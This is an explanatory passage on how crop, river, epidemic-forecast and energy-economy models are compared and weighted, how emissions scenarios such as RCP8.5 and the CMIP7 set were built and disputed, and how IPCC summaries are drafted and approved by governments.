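Climate models simulate temperature and rainfall, but governments also plan for harvests, floods and water supplies. Impact models use climate models' output to simulate crops, rivers and other systems that depend on the weather. An estimate of wheat yields in 2080 therefore depends on an emissions scenario, a climate model, a statistical correction of that model's biases, and a crop model.

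Each step adds uncertainty. Suppose projected yields have a standard deviation of 8% from differences between climate models and 15% from differences between crop models. If the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 15²), or 17%. Perfect climate models would reduce it only to 15%.

### Fixing the climate and varying the impact model

Two projects apply CMIP's approach to impact models. The Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP) covers crops and involves more than 60 institutions, according to *Application of crop growth models in crop yield assessment*. The Inter-Sectoral Impact Model Intercomparison Project (ISIMIP) covers many sectors, including water and agriculture.

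ISIMIP selects a few climate models, adjusts their output to remove biases, and gives the same files to every impact modelling team. Each team runs its model with each set of climate data. To see how much the choice of climate model affects the results, researchers average each climate model's results over all the impact models and compare the averages. They then do the same for each impact model, averaging over the climate models. With so few climate models, hot models can skew the results, and two of the five in the latest round are hot.

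ISIMIP also asks teams to simulate the past using observed weather, so errors in these runs come mainly from the impact model or its other inputs. AMIP's prescribed sea temperatures similarly help isolate errors in the atmosphere model.

### Wheat at four sites

In 2013 AgMIP published what was then the largest standardised comparison of impact models, *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change*. A team led by Asseng compared 27 wheat models with field experiments in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. In the first round, the modellers did not see the measured yields. The simulated yields varied widely, but their median was close to the measured yield at each site.

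The modellers then received the measurements and calibrated their models fully. More than half of the simulated yields now fell within 13.5% of the measured ones, which is the normal variation in wheat field experiments. As with tuned climate models, this match is weaker evidence than the results of the blind round.

Calibration helped much less with the response to climate change. The team simulated a late-century climate with 734 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about twice the baseline. Before full calibration, the standard deviation of the models' responses was 20 to 30% of the mean, and calibration reduced this by only 2 to 7%. Keeping the half of the models that best matched yields across all sites made the spread about 2% larger. Selecting models reduced the spread only when the team chose the best half separately for each site.

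The crop models disagreed most about heat. Half the models were within 20% of the median response to extra carbon dioxide, partly because several developers had used data from open-field experiments with raised carbon dioxide. At high temperatures, the middle half of the models extended 20 to 40% either side of the median. Nobody had tested the models against high temperature and high carbon dioxide together, although future crops will face both.

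When Asseng's team combined 26 wheat models with 16 climate models for the middle of the century, the crop models caused more of the spread than the climate models did. *Climate change impact on wheat and maize growth in Ethiopia* (2022) also found that crop models contributed the most uncertainty. But Asseng's team noted that climate models tend to be the larger source of uncertainty when researchers use one crop model and vary only its parameters, which leaves out the differences between crop models' designs.

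The team also estimated how many crop models a projection needs. For warming of up to 3 °C and 540 parts per million of carbon dioxide, it took at least five models to bring the variation within 13.5%, which makes their average stable but not necessarily accurate.

Maize models gave a similar result for present yields. *Can Crop Models Identify Critical Gaps in Genetics, Environment, and Management Interactions?* compares 23 models in France, the United States, Brazil and Tanzania. The range containing the middle half of the simulated yields was 2 to 4 tonnes per hectare wide when the models were calibrated with little information, and about 1 tonne wide with full information.

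### Why the global crop projections changed

AgMIP and ISIMIP published their first joint projections of global crop yields in 2014, using seven crop models and CMIP5 climate data. The 2021 update used 12 crop models and CMIP6 data. The table shows the average change in global crop productivity from 1983–2013 to 2069–2099 under very high emissions.

| Crop | 2014 round | 2021 round | Middle half of results, 2021 |
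|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | +1% | −24% | −38% to −7% |
| Wheat | +10% | +18% | −2% to +39% |
| Soybean | +15% | −2% | −21% to +17% |
| Rice | +23% | +2% | −15% to +12% |

The new climate data were warmer, by about 0.3 °C on average and more than 0.5 °C in the main maize regions. Carbon dioxide in the scenario was also higher, reaching 1,122 parts per million in 2099 instead of 927. Wheat, soybean and rice benefit from the extra carbon dioxide much more than maize does.

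With carbon dioxide held constant, the old crop models projected a 12% loss of maize production at 4.6 °C of warming over maize land, and the new ones projected a 30% loss at 5.0 °C. If the old models' losses had grown in proportion to the warming, they would have reached only 13%, so nearly all the increase came from changes to the crop models and their inputs. The new models also projected smaller gains from extra carbon dioxide. For soybean and rice, the warmer climate explained much more of the change.

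Projections from the crop models used in both rounds changed by about as much as those from the full ensembles, so the newly added models were not the main reason for the change. Revisions to the existing models and their data must have mattered. The researchers could not fully separate these causes because ISIMIP had updated the climate data, the crop models and the farming data together. Rerunning a few old crop models with the new climate data would have given a clearer answer.

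Crop models' share of the variance for maize fell from 97% to 69%, partly because the crop models agreed better and partly because the new climate models disagreed more. The climate models with the least and most warming differed by about 2.6 °C at the end of the century. The crop models' share can therefore fall even if they have not improved.

There is some reason to prefer the new projections, because the correlation between simulated and observed variability in yields rose from 0.44 to 0.79. However, this tests how crops respond to good and bad years, and the largest projected losses come from temperatures well outside the range observed in those years. The projections also assume that farmers never change their methods, so they estimate the pressure on farming rather than future harvests.

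### Rivers that carry too much water

Global river models disagree even when they receive the same weather. Heinicke and Volkholz (2024), in *Global hydrological models continue to overestimate river discharge*, tested nine ISIMIP models against measurements at 644 gauges. They used the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines three kinds of error:

score = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, β is the ratio of their averages and γ is the ratio of their variability. A perfect model scores 1. A model with a correlation of 0.7, the right variability and 50% too much water scores 0.42.

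The median score for daily flow ranged from −0.43 for the worst model to 0.46 for the best. Seven of the nine models simulated too much water at most gauges. Overall, the nine performed about as well as the models in earlier rounds.

The overestimates were largest in dry regions, where most rain evaporates before it reaches a river. If 500 mm of rain falls in a year and 450 mm evaporates, 50 mm is left for the river. A model that underestimates evaporation by 10% would put the flow at 95 mm, nearly twice the true value. In a wet basin with 2,000 mm of rain and 1,000 mm of evaporation, the same percentage error raises the flow by only 10%. The models also did poorly at high elevations, probably because many represent snow, glaciers and frozen ground badly.

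### Whether to exclude a model that fails

Some hydrologists favour giving every model equal weight ("model democracy"), however poorly it has simulated a particular river. Krysanova, Donnelly and colleagues (2018), in *How the performance of hydrological models relates to credibility of projections*, argue that researchers should exclude or down-weight models that fail in the river being studied.

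One example is the Kizilirmak River in Turkey. A model calibrated for Europe as a whole simulated 68% too little water and projected that the spring flood would disappear. When researchers calibrated the same model to the river, the error in volume fell to about 10%, and the model projected that the flood would shrink but not disappear. The Europe-wide version had started with too little snow, so warming could remove nearly all of it.

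Defenders of weighting models equally reply that no model is best everywhere. *Multicriteria evaluation of discharge simulation in Dynamic Global Vegetation Models* (2015) found this too, but suggested averaging models with weights that vary by region. Another objection is that settings that fit a river best today may fail in a warmer climate. Krysanova and colleagues accept this and recommend harder tests, such as calibrating a model on one climatic period and checking it on a very different one.

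In *How evaluation of global hydrological models can help to improve credibility* (2020), a team led by Krysanova tried weighting in practice, scoring six global models from 0 to 1 in 57 large river basins. WaterGAP2, the only model whose developers had calibrated it to river flow, averaged 0.67. The other five averaged between 0.12 and 0.28, and one of them overestimated flow by 337% on average. In 15 of the basins, no model did well enough to use.

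For projections, the team dropped models that scored below 0.5 and weighted the rest by score. In the Volga, the two remaining models scored 0.5 and 1.0, so they received one third and two thirds of the weight. In the Mekong, where every model did well, weighting made almost no difference. In the Congo, weighting changed the average projection from a decrease in flow in most months to an increase.

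Weighting also narrowed the range of projections in most of the 12 basins examined. Krysanova's team attributed this to better models, not just fewer of them. That explanation is hard to accept for the Congo and the Limpopo, where only WaterGAP2 remained. With one river model, the range no longer includes differences between river models, so it would have narrowed even if that model were wrong. WaterGAP2 also had an advantage in the scoring because its developers had adjusted it to match average flow, and one of the four criteria measured error in average flow.

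The case for excluding a model is strongest when its error is large and directly affects the projection. A model that simulates several times too much water cannot credibly estimate future water shortages. The wheat experiments give little support for selecting the best half of a group of models that all perform reasonably well. If only one model passes, or none, a planner should treat the projection as highly uncertain, even if its range is narrow.

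### Forecasting COVID-19 deaths

Epidemic forecasters find out within weeks whether they were right. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. By May 2022 it had collected 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

Unlike ISIMIP, the Hub let teams use any data and method, but it required a common format. *Chimeric forecasting*, a study that compared the models with human forecasters, describes the rules. Teams predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead and gave 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. The Hub combined the forecasts every week. For case numbers in 2020 and 2021, it took the median of the models' values at each quantile (*Challenges of COVID-19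 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*), which limits the influence of a single extreme forecast.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models, including the ensemble, over 79 weeks. They scored each forecast range by its width, plus a penalty if the outcome fell outside it, and combined the scores for many ranges. Lower scores are better. For a 50% range, the penalty is four times the size of the miss. If a team predicts 100 to 140 deaths and 150 people die, the score is 40 + 4 × 10, or 80. A forecast of 80 to 160 also scores 80, because it is twice as wide but includes the outcome. Forecasters therefore gain nothing by making every range very wide or very narrow.

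Each model was compared with a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's. The ensemble had the lowest error, 39% below the baseline's. The two best individual models came close, at 37% and 36% below, but nobody could have known in advance which models they would be. Nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time.

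The ensemble did worse when the epidemic changed direction. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and so did their median. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Its worst four-week forecasts came in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 models did better.

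Selecting models that predict turning points well is difficult. Cramer and colleagues warn that a test using only those points would reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic changes, even when none occurs. The Hub also could not easily explain why one model beat another, because the teams' data, methods and assumptions all differed at once. ISIMIP's common inputs make such explanations easier.

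### Testing the response and the range

Crop scientists can warm a wheat field or add carbon dioxide to the air around it and measure how the crop responds. They can therefore test the part of a crop model that matters most for its projections. Climate scientists cannot double carbon dioxide for the whole Earth as an experiment, so they have to infer the planet's response from a past in which many things changed at once.

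Repeated forecasts can also show whether stated ranges are as reliable as claimed, which cannot be tested for a projection for 2100. If a 95% range deserves only 80% confidence, a single outcome still has a four-in-five chance of falling inside it, so one test would probably not reveal the mistake. The Hub's ensemble made more than 14,000 state forecasts, and its 95% ranges contained 90% of the outcomes. Neighbouring states and successive weeks resemble one another, so these were not independent tests, but there were enough of them to show that the ranges were slightly too narrow overall and much too narrow in some waves.

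Forecasts can therefore be accurate on average but fail during rapid change. This is a reason for caution about climate ensembles too, but the comparison has limits. Changes in people's behaviour can alter the course of an epidemic, whereas the warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide depends on physics.

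## Energy-economy models and emissions scenarios

The emissions scenarios that climate modellers use come from integrated assessment models, which link the economy, energy, land use and climate. These models use assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy to calculate how people would produce energy and food, and how much greenhouse gas they would emit.

### What the models compute

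Many of these models search for the cheapest way to meet demand within set limits. Suppose a country has three sources of electricity. Each megawatt-hour (MWh) of coal power costs $50 and emits one tonne of CO₂. Solar power costs $60 and emits nothing, but the modeller assumes it can supply at most 60% of the country's electricity. Gas power with carbon capture costs $90 and emits 0.1 tonnes.

| Carbon price per tonne | Cheapest mix | CO₂ per MWh |
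|---|---|---|
| $0 | All coal | 1.0 tonnes |
| $30 | 60% solar, 40% coal | 0.4 tonnes |
| $50 | 60% solar, 40% gas with capture | 0.04 tonnes |

According to the IPCC's *Annex III*, the guide to models and scenarios in AR6's report on cutting emissions, real models repeat this kind of calculation over many decades, and some include hundreds or thousands of technologies. Some models solve for all decades together, as if investors in 2030 already knew the price of batteries in 2070. Others solve one period at a time, without information about later ones.

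The example shows which path would be cheapest if a government charged $50 a tonne and the assumptions about costs and limits were right. It does not predict that any government will do so. The standard low-cost pathways also assume that the whole world adopts the same climate policy almost immediately, between 2010 and 2015 in the studies that AR5 assessed and just after 2020 in those for AR6. The world had not adopted such a policy by 2015, but this did not show that the models had calculated anything wrongly. Because the pathways depend on assumptions like these, comparing them with events can rarely show that they are wrong, so modellers have had to find other ways to check their work.

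### Comparing the models

Energy modellers began comparing their models before climate modellers did. Since 1976 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University has brought modellers together with people from business and government to run common scenarios and work out why the results differ. In 2007 modelling teams formed the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), which helps organise scenarios for CMIP and the IPCC.

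In one kind of diagnostic experiment, every team imposes the same carbon price and reports how far emissions fall. If $100 a tonne cuts emissions by 30% in one model and 60% in another, the difference must come from the models or their assumptions. Like CMIP's abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the experiment isolates each model's response. It cannot show which response is realistic, because governments have never charged a single carbon price worldwide. If the teams assume different technology costs, it also cannot show what caused the difference, and the IPCC notes that modellers have done little to compare those costs.

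### Building the AR6 database

For AR6, IPCC authors gathered published scenarios into one database. *The IPCC Sixth Assessment Report WGIII climate assessment of mitigation pathways* (Kikstra, 2022) reports that teams submitted 2,266 scenarios during a 22-month open call. According to the IPCC, 1,686 passed vetting, and 1,202 of those had enough data to classify by temperature. The table lists the vetting tests, with energy in exajoules (EJ).

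| Quantity | Reference value | Allowed range | Scenarios outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total CO₂, 2019 | 44.3 billion tonnes | ±40% | 23 |
| CO₂ from fossil fuels and industry, 2019 | 37.6 billion tonnes | ±20% | 55 |
| Methane, 2019 | 379 million tonnes | ±20% | 139 |
| Change in fossil and industrial CO₂, 2010–2020 | None | 0 to +50% | 74 |
| CO₂ captured from energy use, 2020 | None | 0 to 250 million tonnes | 77 |
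| Primary energy, 2020 | 578 EJ | ±20% | 73 |
| Nuclear electricity, 2020 | 9.8 EJ | ±30% | 266 |
| Solar and wind electricity, 2020 | 8.5 EJ | ±50% | 377 |

The last column adds up to 1,084, but only 580 scenarios failed, so many must have failed more than one test. IPCC authors chose the thresholds by judgement. The tests check whether a scenario's starting point is roughly right, not whether its path to 2050 or 2100 is realistic. Even the check on the starting point is lenient, since a scenario with only 4.3 EJ of solar and wind power in 2020, about half the real amount, would pass.

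The Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC) is now collecting scenarios for AR7 in a new open database. Its *Historical Vetting* explains that scenarios often fail tests against historical data because they are out of date. The test for CO₂ from energy and industry allows a 20% error in each of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025. A scenario therefore has to follow the trend, which is harder than matching a single year.

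### Why counting scenarios does not give probabilities

The IPCC warns against treating the share of scenarios that use a technology as the probability that the technology is necessary. If 80% of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C use a certain technology, it does not follow that the technology has an 80% chance of being necessary, because some models were used to produce far more scenarios than others, and large comparison projects added many variations on their chosen topics to the scenario database.

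Suppose one model supplies 80 scenarios that each remove about 10 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, a second supplies 15 that each remove 4 billion, and a third supplies 5 that each remove 2 billion. The median across all 100 scenarios is about 10 billion tonnes, but the median across the three models is 4 billion. Researchers can correct for this imbalance by giving less weight to scenarios from the same source, as they can with climate models that share code.

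Reweighting cannot restore scenarios that are missing from the database. The IPCC notes that only "optimistic" models, in which emissions are cheap to cut, can reach the lowest temperature targets. For example, if limiting warming to 2 °C costs 1, 2, 3 and 4% of economic output in four models, the average cost is 2.5%. If the cost doubles for 1.5 °C in the first two models and the other two have no solution, the average reported cost is 3%. The stricter target then appears only slightly more expensive, even though the cost doubled in both models that could meet it.

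Even a perfectly balanced scenario database would not give probabilities, because future emissions depend on political choices that modellers select scenarios to explore. AR6 acknowledged the sampling biases but did not formally correct for them. It reported medians and ranges, and warned readers not to interpret them as likelihoods. Readers can easily overlook this warning because a median with a shaded band looks like a forecast.

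### The seven CMIP7 scenarios

Climate models take too much computing time to run on hundreds of scenarios, so CMIP selects a few. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven. Hausfather estimated the warming from each with FaIR, a simple climate model set to match AR6's assessment of climate sensitivity. The estimates are for 2100, relative to 1850–1900, with 5–95% ranges.

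| Scenario | Storyline | Net CO₂, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
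| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Later cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5 °C as plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |

Each scenario came from a different integrated assessment model, so a comparison between two scenarios mixes the effects of storyline and model. This matters little to a climate modeller, who needs only the emissions, but it could mislead someone comparing energy policies. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the modelling teams for several versions of each scenario, which should help researchers separate the two effects.

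The highest scenario in CMIP6, SSP5-8.5, reaches 4.6 °C in the same simple model, and its predecessor in CMIP5, RCP8.5, reaches 4.9 °C. The 8.5 in both names is the forcing in 2100, in W/m². Because Hausfather used the same climate model for every scenario, the new scenario reaches 3.3 °C rather than the 4.6 °C of SSP5-8.5 entirely because of lower emissions. It emits about half as much CO₂ between 2024 and 2100 as SSP5-8.5. If the recent evidence for a higher transient climate response is right, the warming estimates for both old and new scenarios are too low.

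Van Vuuren and colleagues call the high emissions in the old scenarios implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. They also raised the bottom of the range, because global emissions did not start to fall in 2020 as the lowest CMIP6 scenarios had assumed.

The designers of the new scenarios describe plausibility as a subjective judgement. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the old scenarios, reports that 16 of the 29 people who made the new dataset come from two institutes, IIASA in Austria and PIK in Germany. The design went through several rounds of review, including one by an advisory group of about 80 people. But modellers can share a mistaken opinion about how much coal people will burn, just as climate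 models can share an error.

### Solar power and carbon removal

Solar power is the best-known case of such a shared error. Its cost fell and its use grew faster than most models had projected. According to Pielke's *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, all the CMIP5 scenarios required solar panel costs to fall more slowly after 2011, although they had been falling for decades.

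Modellers limit the growth of solar power partly because electricity grids have to cope when the sun is not shining. This is reasonable, but too strict a limit also distorts the rest of the results. If the modeller in the opening example raises the solar limit from 60% to 90%, the share of gas with carbon capture at $50 a tonne falls from 40% to 10%. The IPCC acknowledges this effect and adds that, with so many interacting technologies, it can be hard to tell which assumption caused a result.

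Critics also object to how much CO₂ is removed from the air in the models' scenarios, for example by planting forests or by burning crops for energy and storing the CO₂ underground. Part of the reason the scenarios include so much removal is discounting, which makes future costs count for less. At 5% a year, $100 spent on carbon removal in 50 years counts as about $9 today, and at 3% as about $23. Most of the models use rates between 3 and 5%. The IPCC notes that lower rates lead to earlier emissions cuts and less net removal when a scenario can overshoot its target.

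All the CMIP7 scenarios with deep emissions cuts rely on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Hausfather puts the total removed by 2150 at 655 billion tonnes in the very low scenario and 2,360 billion in the low-to-negative one. The larger figure equals about 60 years of emissions at today's rate. The low-to-negative scenario also stores about 1,750 billion tonnes underground, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion estimated in one recent study. Many of the engineered removal methods are still at an early stage.

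The modellers' main reply is that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 °C and that temperatures will not fall again without CO₂ removal. Van Vuuren and colleagues also say they considered physical and economic limits on removal, and that the low-to-negative scenario is meant to help scientists study whether warming is reversible. AR6 had already highlighted other pathways, which relied mainly on renewable electricity or lower energy demand.

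These replies justify including some removal, but they do not show that the largest amounts are achievable. The two lowest scenarios end within 0.1 °C of each other in 2100, yet the one with later emissions cuts needs 1,700 billion tonnes more removal. A government that looks only at the final temperature could easily miss that difference.

### The dispute over the old high scenario

In May 2026 President Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC does not create scenarios or decide when to retire them. A group within CMIP designed the new scenarios, and the IPCC's comments on them carried no more weight than any other reviewer's.

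Scientists on both sides agree that many people misused RCP8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that its developers chose it from around the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no new climate policy. But many users called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, writes that banks and consultants treated CMIP6 projections as predictions.

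Schmidt also defends the use of high-emissions scenarios in research. They make the effects of warming easier to distinguish from internal variability, and AR6 could describe a world at 3 or 4 °C only because enough models had reached those temperatures under SSP5-8.5. Pielke, in a comment on Schmidt's article, agrees that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses.

Researchers still disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Pielke argues that it wasn't, because it would have required several times the world's proven coal reserves, a large industry turning coal into liquid fuel, and slower progress in solar power. On this view, climate policy is not the reason the world avoided it. Chris Smith, who worked on the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010, when global coal use had just grown by nearly 50% in a decade.

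A decade of rapid growth justified studying a future with much more coal, but it was weak evidence that the growth would continue for 90 years. Hausfather and colleagues nearly concede Pielke's point, accepting that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been very plausible, though they think a doubling was possible.

Hausfather and colleagues also estimate how much of the improvement is real. SSP5-8.5 is 1.7 °C warmer in 2100 than the current-policy scenario, but they attribute only about 0.7 °C of this difference to progress in policy and technology, because the average scenario without new climate policy in the AR6 database reached about 3.5 °C. That average is a better starting point than the most extreme scenario, but it depends on which scenarios modellers submitted. If those scenarios all exaggerated the role of coal, as Pielke argues, the real progress is smaller. Hausfather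 and colleagues note that many of the scenarios already included some of the fall in clean-energy costs, which would make the estimate of progress too low. Climate Action Tracker, a research project, lowered its own projection from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026, which suggests somewhat more progress than 0.7 °C.

People could misuse the new high scenario in the same way. It assumes that the world burns more fossil fuel than its known reserves contain, though less than estimates that include undiscovered and currently uneconomic deposits. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that the scenario is not business as usual, but Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, expects some users to ignore this warning. Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios because researchers do not agree on how to calculate them, though they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than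 those in between. Withholding probabilities is honest, but it leaves planners to judge which scenarios to prepare for, and many of them judged badly when they used RCP8.5.

More frequent updates would reduce the time users spend relying on outdated scenarios. Schmidt says revisions now seem to take a decade and could be annual if funders made them a priority.

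## Writing, reviewing and approving an IPCC report

The IPCC assesses published research and runs no climate models of its own. One working group covers the physical science of climate, a second covers impacts and adaptation, and a third covers ways to cut emissions. Each writes a long report and a short summary for policymakers, and a synthesis report combines their findings.

### From outline to final draft

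Under the IPCC's rules (2018), work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead with the report and, if so, agree on its outline, schedule and budget. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" even in outlines.

Next, governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a committee of elected scientists, selects from the nominees and can add other experts known for their publications. It must aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of new and experienced authors, and at least one author from a developing country, normally two or more.

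The lead authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed research, and must point out conflicting views that have significant scientific support. Other experts normally have eight weeks to comment. The authors revise the text and send a second draft to experts and governments, who have at least eight weeks to respond. Each government returns one combined set of comments, and the authors then write the final draft.

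Two to four review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the same material, oversee each chapter. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025) describes their job as making sure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. They advise the authors but do not write the chapter. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so reviewers can see why the authors rejected an objection.

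AR6 involved 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*. That is about 250 comments per author. The total indicates how many objections the authors had to address, but it doesn't measure how well they answered them.

### Who can change what

Governments have much more power over the summaries than over the chapters.

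| Text | Who drafts it | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Experts at the scoping meeting | Amend and agree it |
| Chapters | Lead authors | Comment on the second draft, then "accept" the whole report without line-by-line discussion |
| Working group summary | The co-chairs and a team of authors | "Approve" it line by line |
| Longer part of the synthesis report | A team led by the IPCC chair | "Adopt" it section by section |

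Governments may approve a report's summary only if it is consistent with the facts in the chapters. After they accept the report, its authors may change the chapters only to correct small editorial errors or to make them consistent with the approved summary, and they must list any changes in writing.

About 50 people write a working group's summary, according to *Inside the IPCC*, a study based partly on interviews with AR6 authors. An approval session usually lasts a week. The 2021 online session for AR6's physical science summary took eleven days of negotiation and involved about 300 delegates, according to IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible* (2021).

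Delegates consider one sentence at a time, and each sentence stands unless someone objects. If someone does, the authors explain the evidence from the podium and suggest other wording. If that fails, according to De Pryck, a few objectors meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor, while a larger dispute goes to a contact group chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they still cannot agree, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or delete the sentence by consensus.

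The authors judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying report. According to *The Politics of Approval*, this check limits how far delegates can revise a sentence, but does not always stop them from making the sentence vaguer or removing it. Governments would therefore find it hard to insert a false statement, but a few determined delegations can get a true one dropped by holding out until the others agree.

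Authors have some bargaining power too. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write AR5's synthesis report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates agreed to a text the next day.

### The carbon budget's route into the summary

The carbon budget shows how a finding gets from the research literature to a headline. Warming is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a maximum total. For example, if every trillion tonnes causes 0.45 °C of warming and the limit is 0.3 °C away, about 670 billion tonnes can still be emitted. Governments then have to consider how to divide that amount among emitters.

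*Changing climate change* follows this idea through AR5. Once researchers had established it in journals, its supporters could bring it into Chapter 12 of the physical science report and then into the draft summary. The chapter's authors had heard through review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the focus on total emissions, so they took care to back up each sentence in advance.

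At the approval session in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. One objection was that a graph of warming against carbon dioxide left out the other greenhouse gases. This was scientifically fair as well as politically convenient. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved. The headline statement was that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions largely determine warming by the late twenty-first century and beyond.

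### What governments add and remove

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts and final versions of the eight summaries in AR5 and its predecessor, AR4. All eight grew, by 17 to 53%. The table shows what happened to some politically sensitive passages in AR5.

| Passage | Words in draft sent to governments | Words in final summary |
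|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Synthesis report's box on the UN climate convention's objective | 156 | 0 |

The first three passages come from the physical science summary, where governments and authors dealt with disputes by adding explanation. The deleted text was about what countries should do together. The summary on cutting emissions also lost three figures, with ten panels in total, that showed emissions by region or income group. De Pryck links these deletions to the negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, since several governments did not want an IPCC summary to weaken their position.

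Mach and colleagues classified all 886 changes to AR5's summary on impacts. IPCC authors had made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments. Half the purposes that Mach and colleagues assigned to these earlier changes were clarity, scientific rigour or explanation. The 288 changes made in the session were more often about policy relevance or adding examples. Changes to how strongly a statement was qualified made up 6% of purposes in the session and 5% before it, so there is little sign that delegates used the session mainly to add caveats.

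This is the best quantitative evidence on approval, but it probably makes the process look better than it is. One of the researchers, Christopher Field, had been a member of the IPCC's Bureau, and the team chose the summary they knew best. A change they classed as "policy relevance" might look like political pressure to somebody else. Their count also starts with the draft sent to governments, so it misses anything its writers had already left out to avoid trouble.

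*Inside the IPCC* describes such self-censorship as common. In AR6, the third working group dropped from its summary a figure on how feasible different ways of cutting emissions are. Governments had made hostile comments about it, but the literature was also fairly new to the IPCC, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about the figure. It stayed in the longer technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line. The second working group kept a similar figure on adaptation in its summary, and governments approved it, although many countries found it too complex.

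Governments sometimes block additions as well. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that during approval of AR6's synthesis summary in 2023, Finland proposed calling fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out.

### Whether approval binds governments to the science

Supporters of approval argue that governments cannot easily dispute findings they have agreed word by word. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report. The IPCC (2024) describes endorsement as acknowledging that the report is a definitive assessment. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate. The organisers of other global environmental assessments, including one on biodiversity, have adopted a similar procedure.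 Campaigners cite the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

Approval does not always commit a government to the findings, however. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, then added a statement to the minutes that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the US, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the report. Their approval gave negotiators a common text but did not oblige anyone to act on it.

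Critics say that governments reach this common text by making it bland. After the cuts to AR5, some authors complained that they had written a summary *by* policymakers instead of one *for* them. The complaint is well founded on subjects such as who emits most and which treaties have worked. It is weaker for physical science, where most of the contested passages that Mach and colleagues measured became longer and the carbon budget kept its headline statement. The chapters and the technical summary are therefore better sources on national responsibility. Some researchers would move the most controversial political questions to a separate body outside governments' control.

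Approval also partly makes up for an imbalance in where the authors come from. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 60% of the people who drafted summaries for AR5 and AR6 came from just 14 countries, with 14% from the United States and 10% each from Germany and Britain. Thirteen of these countries had a member in the IPCC's scientific leadership. Many developing countries have few authors on the drafting team, but each can take part in the approval session and challenge how richer countries' scientists have framed a problem. This was part of the dispute over grouping countries by income. De Pryck notes, however, that a small group of countries does most of the talking in approval sessions too.

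### Six meetings without a timetable

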